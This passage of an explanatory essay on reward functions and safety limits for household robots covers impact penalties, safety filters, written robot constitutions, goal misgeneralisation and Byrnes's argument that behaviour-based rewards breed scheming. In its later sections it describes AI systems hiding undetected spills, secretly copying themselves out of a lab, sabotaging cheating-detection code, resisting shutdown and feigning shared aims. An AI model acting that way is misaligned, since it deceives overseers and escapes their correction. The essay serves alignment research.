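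Vamplew and colleagues also want robots to keep separate scores for separate objectives after training. A robot could then switch to a different compromise without retraining, and if something went wrong, people could check its records to see which objective it had sacrificed. For example, if a parrot got loose in an automated factory, a system that had never weighed animal safety against production could detect its uncertainty and ask a person or shut down. The researchers admit that such oversight may not be enough for a system far more capable than people.

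The two papers partly address different questions, since Silver and colleagues mainly explain abilities, while Vamplew and colleagues also ask whether the resulting behaviour is safe. Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that having several objectives doesn't by itself rule out a single reward. If the fast and slow policies had been the only options, a penalty of 1,000 points per contact would have worked. The stronger argument for separate scores is that designers can inspect and change them.

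### Penalising side effects without listing them

The limits described so far cover only harms that someone has already named. The general impact penalty mentioned earlier doesn't need a list of harms. An early version, relative reachability, penalises actions that leave the robot less able to reach other situations, so it favours actions the robot can undo.

Alexander Turner and colleagues extended this idea in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designers give the robot n extra goals, which it doesn't pursue. It loses points when an action changes how well it could achieve them, compared with doing nothing:

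$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\text{nothing})\big|$$

Q_i is the return the robot could expect on the i-th extra goal if it pursued that goal from then on. Suppose there are three such goals, and one, worth 9 points, is to put the vase on the windowsill. The quick route past the hall table has a 1 in 10 chance of breaking the vase, so it lowers that goal's expected return by 0.9. If the other two goals don't change and λ is 1, the penalty is 0.3. The detour loses the robot only 0.1 points for the extra time, so the robot takes it.

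This penalty covers the vase only because one of the extra goals involved it, but the goals needn't be carefully chosen. In Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), even randomly generated goals led agents in simple simulated worlds to avoid side effects that nobody had specified. The penalty also applies when an action makes the robot better able to achieve the extra goals, which discourages it from gaining power it doesn't need.

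Designers still have to supply a description of the world that distinguishes a whole vase from a broken one, a definition of "doing nothing", and the weight λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with a weight the system adjusts as it runs, and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

A deeper problem is that the penalty measures the robot's abilities, not people's. The robot may be just as able to move vases and close doors after scalding the father's hand.

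### Blocking unsafe actions

Engineers can check each action before it happens, instead of changing what the robot learns. A filter predicts the result of each movement the policy proposes and replaces the movement if it would leave the robot unable to avoid harm.

For a robot approaching someone who is standing still, the filter could enforce

$$v\le\sqrt{2b\,(x-m)}$$

where v is the robot's speed, b is how hard it can brake, x is its distance from the person and m is a safety margin. If it can brake at 1 m/s², is 0.5 m away and keeps a margin of 0.1 m, it may travel at up to 0.89 m/s. The calculation ignores reaction time, which the factory standards include.

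The filter works however badly the policy has learned, and no reward can outweigh it. But it needs an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings. Suppose the robot is carrying hot tea and can brake at only 0.25 m/s² without spilling it. At 0.89 m/s it needs 1.6 m to stop gently, but the filter has allowed only 0.4 m. The robot must then either hit the person or brake hard enough to spill the tea towards them. And if its cameras miss the cat, the filter can't stop the robot from hitting it.

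Engineers can add a safety filter to a robot that already works. *VLSA* (2025) does this for vision-language-action models, enforcing explicit physical limits on their movements without retraining them. The filter can prevent a collision with an object whose position the system knows, but a robot needs other knowledge to recognise that serving a dish is dangerous because a guest has a nut allergy.

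### Written rules for robots

Google DeepMind researchers call this kind of common-sense knowledge semantic safety. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as keeping soft toys off a hot stove and not serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. Nobody can list all such rules in advance, so the researchers have AI models write many of them.

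Their process starts with a photograph from a robot or a person doing everyday tasks. A vision-language model suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a small child, and an image generator makes the change. The vision-language model then writes a situation, some good and bad instructions, and rules that would exclude the bad ones. The researchers assemble a "constitution" from these rules, which a robot's model reads before deciding whether to carry out an instruction.

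The same process produces test questions for their ASIMOV benchmark, along with others based on hospital injury reports. In one, a robot sorting rubbish next to a curious child is told to ignore the child and crush the rubbish with its gripper. Context matters in these questions. For example, picking up a chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for one clearing a dining table.

A model's judgements matched people's 84.3% of the time when it used the best generated constitution, more often than with human-written constitutions or none. Automatically revising one constitution, mostly by making its rules more general, raised agreement with people from 68.7% to 80.6%. These results date from March 2025, so newer models may do better.

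An 84.3% match means that about one judgement in six differs from people's. This isn't an estimate of how often a home robot would make a dangerous mistake, because the benchmark includes many deliberately risky situations and also covers preferences that have little to do with injury. But the benchmark's questions are about whether an instruction is desirable, and a robot can carry out a desirable instruction badly. For example, any sensible rule would allow "Put the tea on the table", but the robot's arm could still knock the cup into someone's lap.

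Sermanet and colleagues found that long, detailed constitutions held up better when someone had compromised the underlying model, whereas short ones depended more on the model's own good judgement. They don't recommend one constitution for every robot, since laws and customs differ. A family could read a constitution and change it, which is an advantage over a learned reward.

### Training large robot models with safety limits

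SafeVLA uses constrained reinforcement learning to train vision-language-action models to complete tasks while keeping expected safety costs low. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) measures the gap between completing a task and completing it safely.

Later work disputes how much protection such training gives. *VLSA* argues that the training makes unsafe actions less likely but has no way to block them while the robot is running. *ShieldVLA* (2026) adds that adjusting a penalty on total harm often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. Its alternative method uses camera images to estimate whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. Training then rewards the robot for doing the task when it is safe and for recovering when it is close to danger.

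Across five benchmarks, *ShieldVLA* reports 57% less safety cost on average than SafeVLA, and a task success rate 0.13 higher. This is good evidence that safety and usefulness don't always conflict. The method doesn't guarantee safety, because its safety estimate is learned and some safety cost remained.

Physical trials are expensive and dangerous, as the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) also stresses, so this kind of training is limited. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a model that predicts both video of what would happen next and the safety costs, so that a robot can learn from some accidents without causing them. This works only for accidents that the model predicts correctly.

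### What a limit leaves undecided

A limit, like a penalty, needs a harm that can be measured. To be 95% confident from testing that its robot makes no more than 0.005 harmful contacts an hour, the hospital would need about 600 hours of tests, even if no harmful contacts occurred. Contact is one of the easier harms to detect. No sensor reliably counts how often the robot embarrasses a patient. *ShieldVLA* relies on scores from a vision-language model because images rarely come with safety labels for each step. If that model misses a harm, the robot can cause it and still stay within its limit.

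Limits can also make a robot useless. If the hospital allowed no risk of contact, the robot could never leave its charger. A home robot with a strict ban on touching people couldn't feed anyone or help the father up after a fall. Its designers could allow gentle contact during those tasks, but then the robot would have to recognise a fall and determine whether he wants help.

It therefore makes sense to treat different harms differently. A hard limit suits the force on the hand that takes the cup, because no faster delivery would justify a serious injury. Spilt tea can stay in the reward, where the household can weigh it against waiting. An average limit suits rare harms that the robot can't avoid altogether, such as light bumps in a crowded corridor.

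Even a perfect set of limits would not specify what good the robot should do. A robot that stayed in a cupboard could meet every safety limit without helping anyone. One robot might bring the father everything he asks for, while another might encourage him to walk to the kitchen. Both could stay within every limit on force, contact and spills, so the choice between these behaviours still depends on the reward.

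## Does a correct reward function give a robot the right aims?

The drink robot can still go wrong in someone's home even if its reward function ranks all possible runs as the household would and every sensor works. The reward function is part of the training program, but the robot acts on its policy, which the reward shapes only through the situations the robot meets in training.

### What the reward does during training

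Many learning algorithms change a policy by a rule of this form:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,(G-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

θ stands for the numbers inside the policy's neural network. The last term is the direction in which to change them to make action a more likely in situation s. G is the return that followed the action, b is the return the algorithm expected, and α is a small step size. Actions that turn out better than expected become more likely, and actions that turn out worse become less likely.

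The reward affects the policy only through G. Suppose one reward function gives 10 points for handing the drink to the father, and another gives 10 points for bringing it to the armchair. If he sits in the armchair on every training run, both functions produce the same returns, the same changes to θ and the same policy. When he sits in the kitchen, the robot's behaviour depends on which pattern the network picked up more easily, not on which function the designers wrote.

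### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem in CoinRun, a video game in which a program generates the levels. The agent saw only the game's pixels. It started on the left of each level, had to get past enemies and obstacles, and earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

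Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but earns little reward, because it acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. A drink robot that fell over on its first thick carpet would only lack a skill, but one that carried tea smoothly to an empty armchair while the father lay on the kitchen floor would have the skill and the wrong aim. The reward function would correctly score this delivery as a failure, which distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking.

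The agent's value function had also gone wrong, but differently. Across 950 images, it gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and the highest to the spot beside the wall. An agent guided by those values should have stopped at the wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

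The table gives three more tests from the same paper and one from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues.

| Rewarded task | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese in a maze | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Reach a yellow line | Yellow line anywhere | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually chose the gem (89%) |
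| Open chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |
| Visit places in the right order | A guide who knew the order | A guide who got it wrong | Followed the guide despite negative rewards |

The yellow gem is the weakest case, since nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered. The keys are more troubling. Picking one up never brought a reward in itself, but keys appeared more often than open chests, and in training, collecting keys nearly always led to reward.

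Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The maze needed more variety, because agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. Designers therefore have no standard amount of variety to rely on.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) suggests training that minimises the largest regret instead of maximising average reward. Regret is the gap between the reward a robot gets and the most it could have got. Suppose the father is in the kitchen in 1% of training runs and a delivery earns 10 points. A robot that always goes to the armchair averages 9.9 points, so ordinary training puts little pressure on it to change. Its regret in the kitchen runs is the full 10 points, so the proposed training concentrates on those runs. In gridworlds, such methods were more robust than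 ordinary training on random levels, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. They also need a simulator that can put the father in the kitchen.

Researchers designed all these examples so that the learned aim would differ from the intended one, so they don't show how often this happens by accident. In an online discussion, *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, one participant agreed that systems don't yet competently pursue wrong goals by default, but expected this to change as systems become more general.

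### Robots that reach for the old place

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they tested six robot policies, all vision-language-action models, on simulated tabletop tasks. After they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, five models closed the gripper almost only where the requested object had been. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

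The researchers then left the objects where they were and asked for a different one. Three models went to where the original task's object stood, as if the instruction had not changed. The other three, all from the π family, mostly went to where the newly requested object had stood in training.

When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the part of π0.5's network that links names to images shifted towards the bottle's new position, but the arm still usually went to the old one. The instruction could affect the movement by two routes, through the image or directly. By a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object 29 times out of 200. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original layout, the model reached the object 199 times out of 200 even without the direct route, so ordinary tests would not have shown that the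 arm tends to go to the old position when an object moves.

These models learned from demonstrations rather than reward, so the results are not strictly goal misgeneralisation. They do show that a skilled arm can learn to reach for a location when its trainers meant it to reach for an object. High scores can hide this. According to *RageVLA* (2026), recent models succeed well over 90% of the time on the standard version of this benchmark, yet several score zero on almost every test that changes positions or tasks. *RageVLA* addresses this by training with every object in random positions, much like the randomly placed coins.

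### Aims that no training run can separate

Moving the coin works because the agent then earns 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for reaching the wall. Steven Byrnes, who objected to Silver and Sutton's measured signals, points out that the aim of not lying and the aim of not getting caught lying earn the same reward in every training run.

Byrnes (2025), in *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, applies this to a class of rewards that he calls "behaviorist", after the school of psychology that studied only outward behaviour. Such a reward depends on what a system visibly does and on the state of the world, but not on what the system is thinking. Almost every reward function in the research literature is of this kind. His argument runs roughly as follows:

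1. A behaviourist reward can penalise a lie only if something detects it.
2. No detector catches every lie, so some lies pay.
3. "Don't get caught lying" therefore fits the rewards better than "don't lie", and learning favours whatever fits the rewards.
4. A capable learner can judge when it would get caught.
5. The motive extends from small deceptions to large ones, so a powerful system would do serious harm if it were sure of getting away with it, and would hide this until then.

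Suppose the drink robot has to report its spills. It loses 4 points for reporting a spill, 10 for hiding one that someone finds, and none for hiding one that nobody finds.

| Policy | People find 90% of hidden spills | People find 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Admit every spill | −4 | −4 |
| Hide every spill | −9 | −9.9 |
| Hide only the ones nobody will find | −3.6 | −3.96 |

A robot that can't tell which spills people will find earns the most reward by being honest. With the same reward function, a robot that can tell earns more by hiding a few that people won't find. Raising the penalty for getting caught from 10 to 1,000 doesn't deter the second robot, because it never gets caught.

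The example supports the first four steps but not the fifth. Byrnes's own example of large-scale harm is an AI that would secretly copy itself out of its laboratory and gather money and power, because doing so would help it achieve almost any aim. He admits that his basic argument isn't conclusive, since learning algorithms don't generally find the policy with the highest possible return.

Developers might give the system fake chances to misbehave and penalise it when it takes them. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for failed escapes. The prisoner learns which escapes fail, and will still leave if a riot opens the gates. Another objection is that "follow the rules" is simpler to learn than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Byrnes replies that game-playing programs already learn such exceptions, for example that touching a ghost in *Pac-Man* is bad unless the ghost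 has turned blue.

A reader of the essay objected that overseers only need to be good enough that the system can't systematically exploit their mistakes. Byrnes conceded that capable AI assistants might stop a system from becoming very deceptive, but he thinks it would still want to escape control if it knew it could. They disagree partly about whether that desire matters if the system never gets a chance to act on it.

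Byrnes is writing about future "brain-like" AI, which would learn and plan as flexibly as a person. A present-day robot that pushes pegs into holes has nothing to lie about and is unaware that anyone is checking it. Byrnes accepts that keeping a system too limited to deceive works in principle, but doubts that such a system could help protect the world from more powerful ones. A tea-carrying robot doesn't have to do that, so limiting the system's abilities is a sufficient answer for narrow machines.

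### Fitting the reward too loosely or too closely

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes separates learning how the world works from learning what to want. The second process gradually "sculpts" a system's desires to fit its reward function. He calls it over-sculpting when this goes on so long that the desires also fit the reward function's mistakes. For example, an over-sculpted robot rewarded for smiles would want smiles by any means, including threats.

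Developers could stop the process early, but the desires may still be a rough first approximation. This is called under-sculpting, and a simple example is a robot that is attached to the armchair instead of the man. A system might also stop the process itself, just as Byrnes avoids cigarettes so that he never starts to want them. That helps if the system's current desires are good, but it prevents bad ones from being corrected. Byrnes has no general solution to the dilemma.

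### What human social drives might show

People also learn from rewards such as pain and food, and most of them come to care about others even when nobody is watching. Byrnes imagines a powerful being who offers to buy his wife a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a planet of peaceful aliens. He would refuse, even though nobody would find out. He thinks this is because merely thinking about the aliens' suffering feels bad, so the penalty doesn't depend on anyone catching him.

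He suggests that the brain has built-in detectors for faces, voices and touch, which train a second detector to recognise when we are thinking about a person. The second detector still works when other people are absent, but it learns only when they are present, so we never learn that an absent friend's pain is harmless to us.

Kingsford's reward for robots doesn't change if the father is in pain in another room, where the robot can't see his face. The kind of reward Byrnes has in mind would fall as soon as the robot concluded that the father was in pain. To build such a reward, designers would need a program that could detect that conclusion inside the robot's network.

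Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) divides the useful drives into two kinds. "Sympathy Reward" comes from thinking that someone else feels good, and "Approval Reward" comes from thinking that someone thinks well of you. Byrnes expects that sympathy alone could lead a powerful AI to keep everyone drugged and blissful. He hopes that approval would add honesty, respect for people's wishes and pride in behaving well.

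Much of this is still conjecture. Byrnes says his account of the brain needs far more experimental data, and neuroscientists disagree about how much the brain uses reinforcement learning. An AI with these drives might sympathise with teddy bears or fail to sympathise with people. Human honesty may also depend on some chance of getting caught. If so, it could disappear in an AI far more powerful than anyone around it. In the comments on another essay, Byrnes says he is very concerned that Approval Reward won't work in such an AI, though he has no proof that it can't.

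Looking at a system's thoughts doesn't guarantee that it will have the right aims either. Rewards for curiosity depend on what a system already knows, and Byrnes thinks they make the problem worse. One reader pointed out that a system could learn to fool a sincerity detector just as it learns to fool an outside observer.

Human drives are evidence that a reward function can produce care for others, at least in some people who grow up among other people, but engineers can't yet tell from them what reward function to write. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

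### Do trained systems pursue reward itself?

Alexander Turner argued in 2022 that trained agents generally don't optimise for reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those computations may be about coins, walls or cups of tea. The CoinRun agent fits this view because it ran past the coin, the only source of reward. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that doesn't pursue reward may not pursue what its designers intended either.

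Others expect reward-seeking to become more common. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it a natural hypothesis, because seeking reward is a simple goal that works without unnecessary intermediate reasoning. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. A robot trained on one task can do well by learning about cups, but for a robot trained on thousands of tasks, "do whatever earns reward here" may be the only rule that works for all of them. If the model is right, the varied training that stops a robot from pursuing the armchair could encourage it to pursue reward instead. The model does not show whether this happens in real systems.

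The answer matters for reward tampering, in which a robot interferes with the sensors or memory behind its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. As long as a system can't interfere, it raises its reward by doing the task, so training can't show whether it has learned to pursue the task or the reward. The difference appears once it can interfere.

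A robot that stops learning before delivery receives no rewards in the home, so it has no immediate incentive to tamper with the rating. One that keeps learning from the father's evening rating could press the rating button itself. Its makers can keep the rating on a device that the robot can't operate.

### What robots may inherit from language models

Many robot policies now start from models pretrained on human text and images. This pretraining may give a system most of its motives, including a tendency to help people, before it receives any reward. Byrnes accepts that today's language models get most of their competence from pretraining, but he expects heavier reinforcement learning to weaken pretraining's good influence. A reader replied that pretraining supplies many possible behaviours and that later rewards select among them.

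The tests of robot arms give a small reason for caution, because they show that later training can weaken what a model learned in pretraining. The three π models started from the same pretrained model, which could follow a moved object in an image. After robot training, only π0.5 still showed this ability clearly. This evidence is about vision rather than aims.

Two experiments from 2025 tested whether learning to cheat changes a language model's behaviour more widely. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Mia Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models to imitate examples of low-stakes cheating, such as exploiting a crude method of grading a poem. The models went on to cheat in new settings, and the largest, GPT-4.1, also gave harmful advice and tried to avoid being shut down.

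In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat tests of its code, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks. Once it had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious requests and pretended to share its developers' aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Standard safety training made it behave well in ordinary conversations but not in all tasks where it acted on its own. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the other misbehaviour, even though the model still cheated.

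The last result suggests that the spread depends on what the model associates with cheating. In human writing, people who cheat tend to do other bad things, so a model that learns to cheat against its instructions may start to behave badly in other ways too. A peg-insertion policy trained from nothing hasn't been trained on such writing, so if it learns to fool its camera, there is no obvious reason for it to go on to sabotage. The spread is more plausible in a home robot that plans and talks with a language model, especially if its makers train that model with the same flawed rewards as its movements.

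Neither experiment involved a robot, but someone could run a similar one in simulation. One group of robots would train with a reward function that has a loophole, which lets them score well with nearly empty cups, and another group would train with the loophole closed. Researchers would then ask both groups about spills that no camera had recorded. If the first group lied more often, a flaw in the reward for pouring tea would have made the robots less honest about something else.
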